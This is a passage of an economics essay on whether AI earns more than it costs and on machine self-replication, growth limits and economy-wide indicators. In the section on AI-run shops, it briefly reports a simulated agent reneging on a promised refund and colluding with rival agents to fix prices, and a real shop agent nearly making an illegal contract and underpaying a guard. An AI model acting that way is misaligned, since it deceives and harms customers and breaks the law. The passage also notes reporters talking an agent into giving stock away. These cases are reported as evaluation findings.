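Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task more generally. The first version of his paper, from August 2026, included a result, which he withdrew in November. One version of his index rises by 36% a year, with a 95% interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. The main problem is that he had token counts from only one point, in summer 2026, and had to assume that each model had always used the same number. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's analysis, so his uncertain result isn't evidence against the thirteenfold fall Epoch AI found.

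Even his estimate per token ranges from a 29% to a 59% fall per year, depending on how he treats measurement error and possibly contaminated tests, and he can't settle which treatment is right. In his main index, the whole decline happened in 2025, and prices at a given capability didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Seven months is too short to show that the decline has ended. But if it had, the market for AI work would be moving towards a fixed stopping point, unless models kept learning tasks worth more to buyers.

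### More code, but how much more software?

Cheap work adds to revenue only if customers benefit from more of it. Programming is a good place to check this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. He et al. (July 2026) found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) doubled at one firm.

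The gap between 180% and 30% could mean that extra code is worth less and less, but a bottleneck could also produce it. A team might spend 36% of its time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and dealing with users. If AI made the coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, the team would finish 30% more releases, and each release could be as valuable as before. If AI could then do the testing too, output would start rising again.

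The downloads are better evidence of value. If developers publish more software and people don't download more of it, the average new release is attracting fewer users. But download counts leave out the software that many companies write only for their own use, and a small improvement to a popular program may be worth more than a new program. New software can also take years to gain users.

The doubling of pull requests at one firm is harder to interpret. Programmers who use AI may split their work into smaller changes, so twice as many pull requests needn't mean twice as much work. We also can't tell from one firm what happens when all its competitors do the same. None of these figures compares the value of a firm's first uses of AI with the value of its later ones, so we can't tell from them whether the gain shrinks with scale.

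Surveys suggest that most firms haven't adopted enough AI for saturation to be the main limit. Svanberg and colleagues cited earlier research in which fewer than 6% of American firms used AI, although those firms had 18% of all employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The older figure isn't directly comparable, but in both cases most firms didn't use AI. A firm also counts as a user whether it has automated a whole department or has one employee who writes emails with a chatbot.

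Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Some firms may still be paying for the customisation and retraining that come before any savings. The survey relies on managers' own reports, and a manager may not know what the company would have earned without AI.

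### Shops run by AI

An AI system that runs a business has to do many tasks in a row, and its mistakes reduce its profit. Running a business is therefore a small-scale test of whether AI can earn more than it costs.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated version called Vending-Bench in 2025. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Its score is its cash plus the value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while one person who tried the simulation scored $844. Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In bad runs, agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and then often turned to strange, unrelated behavior instead of recovering.

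The score leaves out the cost of running the agent. A run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written at the time, so 20 million tokens would have cost between $60 and $300. After subtracting that, the average run would still have made a profit of more than $1,400, while the worst run would have lost several times the loss in its score.

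Newer models do much better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a harder version of the simulation that covers a full year. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Some of the model's methods would also be expensive in real life. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and when it competed with other agents, it arranged with them to keep prices high. The simulation doesn't include the cost of lawsuits, though Monroe counted liability among the costs that AI has to cover.

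In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge. In about a month, the value of the business fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

The losses came from bad judgement rather than a lack of customers. Claude did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It bought metal cubes as a novelty item and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and kept doing so after one of them pointed out the problem.

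A second round later in 2025 used newer versions of Claude, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and another AI agent as the shop's chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thought making Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting a price had helped more than adding the chief executive, which approved most requests for lenient treatment. People still had to step in. Claude was ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions, which US law prohibits, and to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

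The customers at Anthropic were mostly colleagues who knew about the experiment. When the Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked Claude into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Anthropic's published results for Project Vend don't include the full cost of the computing or of the engineers who built and supervised the system. Suppose a shop makes $200 a week before these costs, and its agent uses $50 of computing. The remaining $150 pays for three hours of human help at $50 an hour, so an engineer who spends one morning a week correcting the agent's mistakes would use up the whole profit. Running the same agent in a thousand shops would spread the engineering cost, but people would still have to restock the fridge in each shop.

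## Engineering estimates of machines that build machines

An AI shopkeeper needs people to restock the fridge because AI can do much less physical work than office work. Monroe's last two thresholds, physical and AGI criticality, would be reached if machines could do most or all of the work of making more AI and more machines. He expected exponential growth in both cases.

Monroe also wrote in the thread that people could keep supplying whatever the machines couldn't make, even at AGI criticality. But then the workforce would limit growth at both thresholds and they would differ little, so AGI criticality is a useful idea only if the machines don't need human workers.

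### Why fixed recipes lead to exponential growth

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, studied an economy whose industries make goods out of one another's products. Suppose there are only two goods, robots and steel, and making either takes a year. The work wears out some robots and uses up some steel:

| | To make one robot | To make one tonne of steel |
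|---|---|---|
| Robots used up | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tonnes of steel used up | 0.8 | 0.1 |

To find the fastest steady growth, let s be the number of tonnes of steel for each robot, and let k be the factor by which both goods multiply in a year. The economy can use up only what it has at the start of the year, so:

robots: k × (0.3 + 0.1s) = 1

steel: k × (0.8 + 0.1s) = s

Dividing the steel equation by the robot equation gives s² + 2s − 8 = 0, so s is 2 and k is also 2. An economy with 100 robots and 200 tonnes of steel can therefore make 200 robots and 400 tonnes of steel in a year. Making the robots uses 60 of the original robots and 160 tonnes of steel, and making the steel uses the remaining 40 robots and 40 tonnes.

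The economy can double again the next year because the recipes don't change with its size. Cunningham and colleagues called exactly exponential growth a knife-edge that requires a coincidence or some mechanism. Fixed recipes are such a mechanism, and they are the strongest argument for the word "exponential" in Monroe's table.

If owners consume part of their profits, growth is slower but still exponential. *Von Neumann System*, an online guide to the theory on the HET Website, shows that the growth rate equals the rate of return multiplied by the share of profits that owners reinvest. In the example, the return is 100% a year, so if the owners consume half their profits, the economy grows by 50% a year.

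As in the growth models, better recipes would speed up this growth, and a fixed supply of land, ore or people would eventually stop it.

### Three stages of growth

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how an economy might move from human workers to machines that reproduce. In the first stage, AI directs people who do physical work, for example by watching through their phone cameras and giving them advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Better advice might double workers' productivity, better management might triple firms' productivity, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers.

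Multiplying these factors gives 12, but they probably overlap. Well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers and equipment, and AI advice alone won't give other firms the same equipment. Even if the estimate is right, the gain comes only once, because AI can't make more people.

In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. This estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of buildings and equipment. Reinvesting all of that value in new buildings and equipment would double the stock in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to about a year.

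They also expect the doublings to get faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They think the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Suppose it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three then take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total time never exceeds six years, so in theory the number of robots becomes infinite by then. This growth is super-exponential, faster than Monroe claimed.

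The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. But fruit flies don't need to build things like power stations to reproduce, so their speed is weak evidence about machines that would have to rebuild a whole economy.

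Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their doubling times assume that people reinvest everything they produce. People reinvest only about 20% today, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

### A growth rate from American factories

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts about growth after AGI, applies von Neumann's method to the United States. It uses government data on 398 industries, including what they buy from one another, how much equipment they need and how fast that equipment wears out. The calculation is like the one for robots and steel, but with 398 goods. It assumes that machines replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

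If labour were free and people reinvested everything, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, so output would multiply by about 1.84 each year and double in 1.1 years. The table shows the doubling times in years as more realistic assumptions are added one at a time.

| Assumption added | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts, with maintenance | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
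| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Owners have to buy robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and drilling need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment takes a month to start producing, and buildings take six | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The author expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Calculations for 18 industrial countries gave broadly similar growth rates, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

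Robots and computing add little to the doubling time because the fastest-growing economy would spend only about 2% of its output on them. It would mostly produce what factories are made of. Construction would rise from 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, the doubling time at today's operating hours would increase from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

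The American economy is a long way from that mix, and a poor mix delays growth. Suppose the robot economy starts with 100 robots but only 50 tonnes of steel. It could spend its first year making 200 tonnes of steel and about 38 robots while most of the existing robots stood idle. It would then have about 106 robots and 200 tonnes of steel, and could start doubling a year later than it would have with the right mix.

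Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this delay for the United States, using energy production to measure progress because every industry needs energy. If factories ran round the clock, people saved half of what the economy produced and new capital took six months to start working, energy production would double in 4.3 years. The next doubling would take 2.3 years. Saving more than about 70% wouldn't help much, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Repurposing old buildings would shorten the delay by a few months at most.

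These are estimates of what is physically possible if a planner always invests in the right industry. Real companies have to guess which industries will grow, and they sometimes build too much of one thing. The calculation also starts on the day machines can do every job, so we can't use it to predict when that day will come.

### The robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Part 1 gives a much shorter time than any of these. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works every hour of the year does about $260,000 of work at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. But humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the calculation assumes that an hour of robot work will still be worth $30 after many more robots have arrived.

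| Value of an hour's work | Time to repay $30,000, before running costs |
|---|---|
| $30 | 6 weeks |
| $10 | 18 weeks |
| $3 | 14 months |
| $1 | 3.4 years |
| $0.50 | 6.8 years |

A robot that lasts five years has to earn at least $0.68 an hour to pay for its replacement, plus enough to cover electricity, repairs and computing.

The first robots would hardly affect the value of work. A robot that never stops works about as many hours as four people, so a million robots would be like four million workers added to the more than three billion the world already has. A billion robots would more than double the amount of work available. If the elasticity of demand for work is 2, the hourly value falls from $30 to $0.68 when the total amount of work has grown about 1,900-fold. If the elasticity is 1, a 44-fold increase is enough. The value could stay high for longer if factories and equipment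 multiplied along with the robots, as they do in the flat stretch of Caballero's model.

Even if the value stayed at $30, the number of robots wouldn't double every six weeks. A robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years of production, but a rapidly growing robot population needs new factories straight away. Davidson and Hadshar found that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would repay its price in five months, but they raised the doubling time to between one and two years after allowing for new factories. They then lowered it to about a year because AI would make robots cheaper to build.

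One reader of Part 1 asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Another answered that automated factories could keep building factories whether or not anyone wanted cars. A third suggested that people might use the output for an arms race or to remake the world to fit their ideology. Somebody still has to want the result enough to pay for it, as in the debate over Byrnes's trilemma.

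### When people still do 5% of the work

At physical criticality, growth stops when no more people are available for the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose the industries that make AI and robots employ 1% of all workers, and machines then take over 95% of the tasks. On the same assumptions as in Monroe's example, the existing staff could then produce 20 times as much. If all other workers joined them, there would be 100 times as many workers, so output could rise 2,000-fold, or about 11 doublings.

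In general:

largest possible increase = final share of workers / (starting share of workers × share of tasks that stay human)

| Tasks that stay human | Industry grows from 1% of workers to 100% | From 1% to 10% | From 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000-fold (13.3 doublings) | 1,000-fold (10.0) | 500-fold (9.0) |
| 5% | 2,000-fold (11.0) | 200-fold (7.6) | 100-fold (6.6) |
| 20% | 500-fold (9.0) | 50-fold (5.6) | 25-fold (4.6) |

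The last column may be closer to the truth if "inputs to more AI and more machines" includes mines, power stations and building sites as well as chip and robot factories.

Reducing the share of tasks left to humans from 20% to 1% removes 95% of the remaining human work but adds only 4.3 doublings of output, or about four years of growth if output doubled every year. Physical criticality could therefore transform the economy even if machines never learned a fifth of the tasks.

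Workers would also seem plentiful until late in the expansion. In the 2,000-fold case, the industry would need fewer people than it has today for the first four doublings. But the eleventh and last doubling would require half of all workers to change jobs, within a year if growth kept its pace. Farming, health care and other essential work would still need people, so growth would slow well before then. Rising wages would then encourage companies to automate more of the remaining tasks. Companies might also find ways to use less human work per machine, which would raise the limit on growth, as in the weak-link models.

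### Is factory work easy for machines to learn?

Monroe expected the human share of tasks to be very small. He claimed that a machine can measure the results of more than 99% of the subproblems in building a robot or a computer, usually immediately. An engineer who changes a chip design can measure its speed, power use and errors, and can test each part separately, down to a single transistor. A lawyer, by contrast, can't repeat a trial with the same jury to find out whether a different argument would have worked. Monroe also noted that even chip factories, which do some of the hardest manufacturing, eventually get more than 90% of their chips to work.

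The commenter who disagreed with him replied that lawyers get objective results too, since they win, lose or settle each case, and argued that an AI chip designer would almost always work on designs unlike those in its training data. Monroe answered that AI wouldn't have to invent better chips, because it could reproduce existing designs with small changes. This is a good reply as far as reproduction is concerned, since machines can multiply using today's production methods, as they do in von Neumann's model.

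Monroe's argument is weaker where he assumes that people measure everything they could. An engineer with industry experience said in another discussion that most factories don't collect enough data to show whether a change helped, unless something obviously breaks. Chip factories are an exception because they can't work without such data. The engineer thought better data collection would solve much of the problem, so the lack of data may delay automation rather than prevent it.

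Some results also take years to appear. A new solar panel delivers power on its first sunny day, but its owner won't know for a long time whether it will last 25 years. Accelerated tests help, but they can miss faults that appear only in normal use. A machine's lifespan matters for reproduction because a machine that wears out too soon can't produce its own replacement.

The order in which AI has learned tasks also doesn't fit Monroe's theory well. AI systems write essays and summarise legal documents, where feedback is often slow or subjective, but humanoid robots still do very little useful work. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to come later because there is less data about how people do them, and because working in the real world is slow and expensive. Programming fits the theory better, since a computer can test code within seconds. But programming also has plenty of training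 data and needs no physical equipment, so AI's progress there can't show that quick feedback is enough.

Even if Monroe is right about the 99%, people might have to do the other 1%. The industry would then have reached physical criticality but not AGI criticality, and its growth would be limited to 10,000-fold, as shown in the table above.

### How long will machines need people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without people, which is close to AGI criticality. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

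Lee bases much of his view on robots that have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the discussion, he wrote about Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. They seemed to work well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects the reasons are repairs, the human help the robots need and low profit margins.

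Lee expects humanoid robots to have similar problems. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. Robots also wear out. He gives the example of one that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has failed.

At $30 an hour, a robot earns about $5,000 in a week of nonstop work. If it then needed replacing, it would have earned only a sixth of its $30,000 price, too little to buy another. If it could instead be repaired for $1,000, it would still make a good profit, at least until the value of its work fell. So whether such a robot can pay for more robots depends on its repair costs and the hourly value of its work.

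Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make them much more useful. She suggests that once everyone agrees the bodies are good enough, forecasters should extrapolate the growth in production. If companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Lee similarly expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to robots on that scale, so much of their disagreement is about when the prototype will arrive.

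They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know how to keep particular machines running. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future AI systems to learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

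Chip production could slow growth even if AI learned all this. In a comment on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year with current technology might be very difficult. The author, who hadn't studied the question in detail, doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs. But a small part can still limit growth if nothing can replace it. The division into 398 industries may also hide this problem, because ordinary electronics factories can't make advanced chips just by spending more.

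Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. The industry could then still grow thousands-fold if the workforce were its only limit. But he points out that these people have to be in the right places. A mine in Chile needs someone in Chile, even if Europe has plenty of spare workers. He thinks an AI-run economy would need tens of millions of people in practice, while Cotra thinks thousands could plausibly be enough.

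### Energy, minerals and permits

Materials may limit growth before the workforce does. Part 1 estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. There is plenty of coal, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to switch to electricity from other sources, which need more equipment.

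With round-the-clock shifts, this would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 a year using nuclear power, or to 0.45 using solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030. The main estimates include a much smaller fall, to 0.70. With the same construction delays added, the doubling time would be about 1.6 or 1.7 years instead of the 1.2 in the earlier table. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable solar supply, and the author agreed, so growth on solar power alone would probably be even slower.

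Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points to savings that could offset some of this. Factories without people need fewer offices, and their vehicles don't need driver's cabs.

Metals are a smaller problem at first. Iron is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. The author estimates that worsening ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first few doublings. But the copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and it might be only 0.15% in the ore for an economy ten times as large. Below roughly 0.1%, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

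A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, while the workforce calculation allowed for 11. Suppose the industry that grows 2,000-fold uses 5% of the world's copper today. With the same recipes, it would eventually use 100 times the world's current production, or about 2.3 billion tonnes a year. The author estimates total copper resources, including undiscovered ones, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which would last less than three years at that rate. The recipes would therefore have to change long before the workforce ran out, and growth would stay exponential only if better technology made up for the worse ore.

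Sunlight allows much more growth than copper does. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 by 2025, so reaching 100 trillion would take 30 doublings. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the robots and run their factories, so the real limit is lower. Machines would have to be able to mine and build in space before they could approach Monroe's limit, which is the elements in the solar system.

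Permits could stop the growth from being exponential much earlier. Monroe listed arguing for land and mineral permits among the tasks that lack quick, objective feedback. Long waits for permits needn't slow growth much if companies can apply years in advance, because they don't have to buy equipment while they wait. A limit on the number of permits is more serious. If an industry has 100 power stations and regulators approve 50 more each year, it grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third, even if robots could build them faster.

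## Economy-wide statistics, investor expectations and forecasts

If machines had begun to multiply without being held back by a lack of workers or permits, national statistics would eventually show output growing faster and a larger share of income going to the owners of machines. Economists have listed measurable signs of this change. Others have calculated how much growth would justify what companies invest in AI.

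### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, firms spend more and more on information capital. Growth then accelerates because information capital helps to produce more information capital. If the elasticity is below 1, the work computers can't do eventually limits growth, as in Jones's argument about weak links.

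In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and made information capital 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. He then looked for early signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| What Nordhaus measured | What should happen as a singularity approaches | His result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | It is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
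| Productivity growth | It rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | Positive |
| Capital compared with output | It rises faster and faster | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises towards 100% | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology, which could reveal gains that official figures miss | It rises | Negative |

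Even the positive results suggested that rapid growth was decades away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. But this projection assumes a constant pace and would miss any acceleration, so it mainly shows that nothing dramatic had started by 2015.

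Nordhaus also studied consumer demand, which matters more directly for economic criticality because price cuts raise revenue only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1. Information technology's share rose as its prices fell, but its six categories didn't consistently show an elasticity above 1, so the history of computing doesn't guarantee that cheaper AI will bring in more money.

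### The Stanford tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of these tests every month: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because both are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which might rise at first but should fall once each machine produces much more.

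The lab now follows 12 American indicators. All of them should rise if growth becomes explosive. These are the readings of 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Why it should rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | A shortage of workers no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
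| Growth in output per hour of work | Machines replace human hours | Neutral |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be richer save less | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Machines do more of the work | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the whole supply chain | Machines make more of the machines | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | The same | Neutral |
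| Information equipment's share of business equipment | Firms buy more computing power | Mild |
| Software's share of software and research capital | Software becomes more important | Mild |
| Software and research's share of business assets | The same | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | More machines need more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | The same | Mild |

In June the interest rate was still neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

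Both indicators rated "strong" are continuing old upward trends. The lab estimates how much each indicator normally fluctuates and compares recent values with its level in 2010. Values in the top 5% of the expected range count as strong evidence, the next 15% as mild, and the bottom 20% as contradictory. Suppose a share was 36% in 2010, normally fluctuates by no more than 2 points, and has risen by 0.3 points every year since. By 2026 it is almost 41%, which counts as strong evidence even though it rose no faster after ChatGPT's release than before.

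Six of the 12 indicators are in the top 20% and none are in the bottom 20%. With only ordinary fluctuation since 2010, about two or three would be in each group. But several indicators overlap, and trends that began before modern AI explain at least part of the difference.

The two supply-chain measures come closest to Monroe's AGI criticality. When someone buys a $1,000 computer, part of the money ends up as wages at the manufacturer, the chip factory, the mine and so on, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines would make machines without paid human work. The measure for electronics is flat or falling slightly.

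No indicator compares what AI earns with what it costs. AI companies could achieve economic criticality while all 12 stayed neutral.

### How late the statistics would be

The AI industry is still small compared with the economy. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $108 billion a year, about 0.3% of American GDP. Ordinary fluctuations in economic growth could hide a contribution of less than one percentage point. Suppose the two companies covered their costs and all their revenue were extra American output, which exaggerates its effect. If their revenue doubled every year, it would add more than one percentage point to growth only in the third year. At 30% growth a year, this would take about a decade.

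Data-centre construction appears in the statistics sooner, but it is evidence of a different threshold. GDP includes a data centre when builders put it up, whether or not customers ever pay enough to cover its cost. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the end of 2025, according to the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics. That growth could come entirely from investment criticality. The figure is also harder to interpret because statisticians subtract the cost of imported chips when they calculate GDP.

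In the note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve staff members Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the gap isn't clearly widening. They conclude that the economy is still in a construction phase. With earlier technologies of this kind, productivity gains appeared years after the investment.

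Some gains from AI may not appear in the statistics at all. For many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If a translation firm uses AI to halve its prices and translates twice as many documents, its revenue stays the same. Unless the statisticians notice the full price cut, they will record too little growth.

One recent estimate may be an early sign of such gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks earlier investment in AI is beginning to pay off, but wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. He also co-founded an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. His own lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth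 in July.

Effects on particular groups of workers may be visible earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2% a year in the least exposed. Other researchers attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Even if AI caused it, this would mean only that employers find AI cheaper than some junior workers at today's prices, which may not cover the AI companies' costs.

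### What AI investment implies

Investors act on what they expect, so their spending might reveal growth before the statistics do. In the NBER working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

In this model, a company keeps investing until the last project just pays for itself. Investors require a return of 15% a year and a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so the last dollar invested has to produce 40 cents a year. If productivity rises by some factor, companies can increase their capital by the same factor before the last dollar again produces only 40 cents. The growth in capital therefore shows how large a productivity gain companies expect.

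Let m be that factor. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022, which would maintain $620 billion of capital. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they have to replace what wears out of the original capital in the first year, expand it m-fold, and then replace what wears out of the larger amount for three years:

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m) = 2,452

The right-hand side is actual and expected investment over the four years, in billions of dollars. The solution is an m of about 2.7:

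| Use of the money, 2024–2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out original capital | $155 billion |
| Expanding capital from $620 billion to $1,667 billion | $1,047 billion |
| Replacing worn-out capital for three more years | $1,250 billion |
| Total | $2,452 billion |

The 2.7-fold gain applies only to the AI sector, which the model puts at about 3% of the economy before the boom. Multiplying 3.1% by the extra 1.7 gives an increase in GDP of a little over 5%. (Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is an unrelated figure for the whole economy.)

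Wachter and Wachter then add two possible further jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030. They give each a 50% probability because that represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from the investment figures. The other two depend on jumps whose probability the economists chose.

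The 2.7 figure depends on uncertain spending data. Spending in 2027 makes up 44% of the total, and it is the economists' own estimate, because none of the companies had published a forecast. Some of the 2022 spending also went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, the same calculation gives a 4.4-fold gain. The effect on GDP would still be about 5%, because the AI sector would have started at half the size.

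### Why investor belief is not proof

The calculation can't show that AI has achieved economic criticality, because it starts by assuming that the investment pays for itself. If customers want less AI than the companies expect, the same $2,452 billion will be evidence of a mistake. Wachter and Wachter give the example of the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed.

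Competition could also lead to too much investment even if everyone is right about the technology. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half the market, together they will have two and a half times the capacity the market needs. Wachter and Wachter calculated the gain each company would have to expect if it believed it would be the only survivor. This ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so this kind of rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. Companies could also invest too little, if their managers are cautious or they are trying to keep prices high.

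The estimate can eventually be checked against company accounts. Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector's output at $870 billion a year before the boom and about $2.34 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That increase of $1.47 trillion is almost 14 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud companies' advertising and AI services could account for only part of the increase.

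Falling prices make the 2.7-fold gain harder to reach. The model has no demand curve for AI work, so the gain has to be in the value of the work. If the elasticity of demand is 2 and the demand curve doesn't shift, the sector has to do about seven times as much work to earn 2.7 times as much.

The model also gives a reason to doubt interest rates as a warning sign. With a fairly standard level of caution among investors, an economy dominated by AI would grow by about 7% a year on average, but the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, because growth would be so uncertain that people would still want safe assets. The extra return investors demand for holding shares would rise by about three percentage points. A modest rise in interest rates, like the one behind Stanford's "mild" reading, could therefore reflect very different expectations.

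### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from tasks instead of investment. He calculates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving on them. MIT Sloan reports that he expected AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. An average saving of about 13% on those tasks would raise productivity by 0.66%.

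Acemoglu's often-quoted 0.7% is the cumulative rise in total factor productivity over ten years. The 2024 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gave an upper limit of 0.71%, and the later abstract in The Living Library's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* lowered it to 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, because higher productivity encourages investment, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

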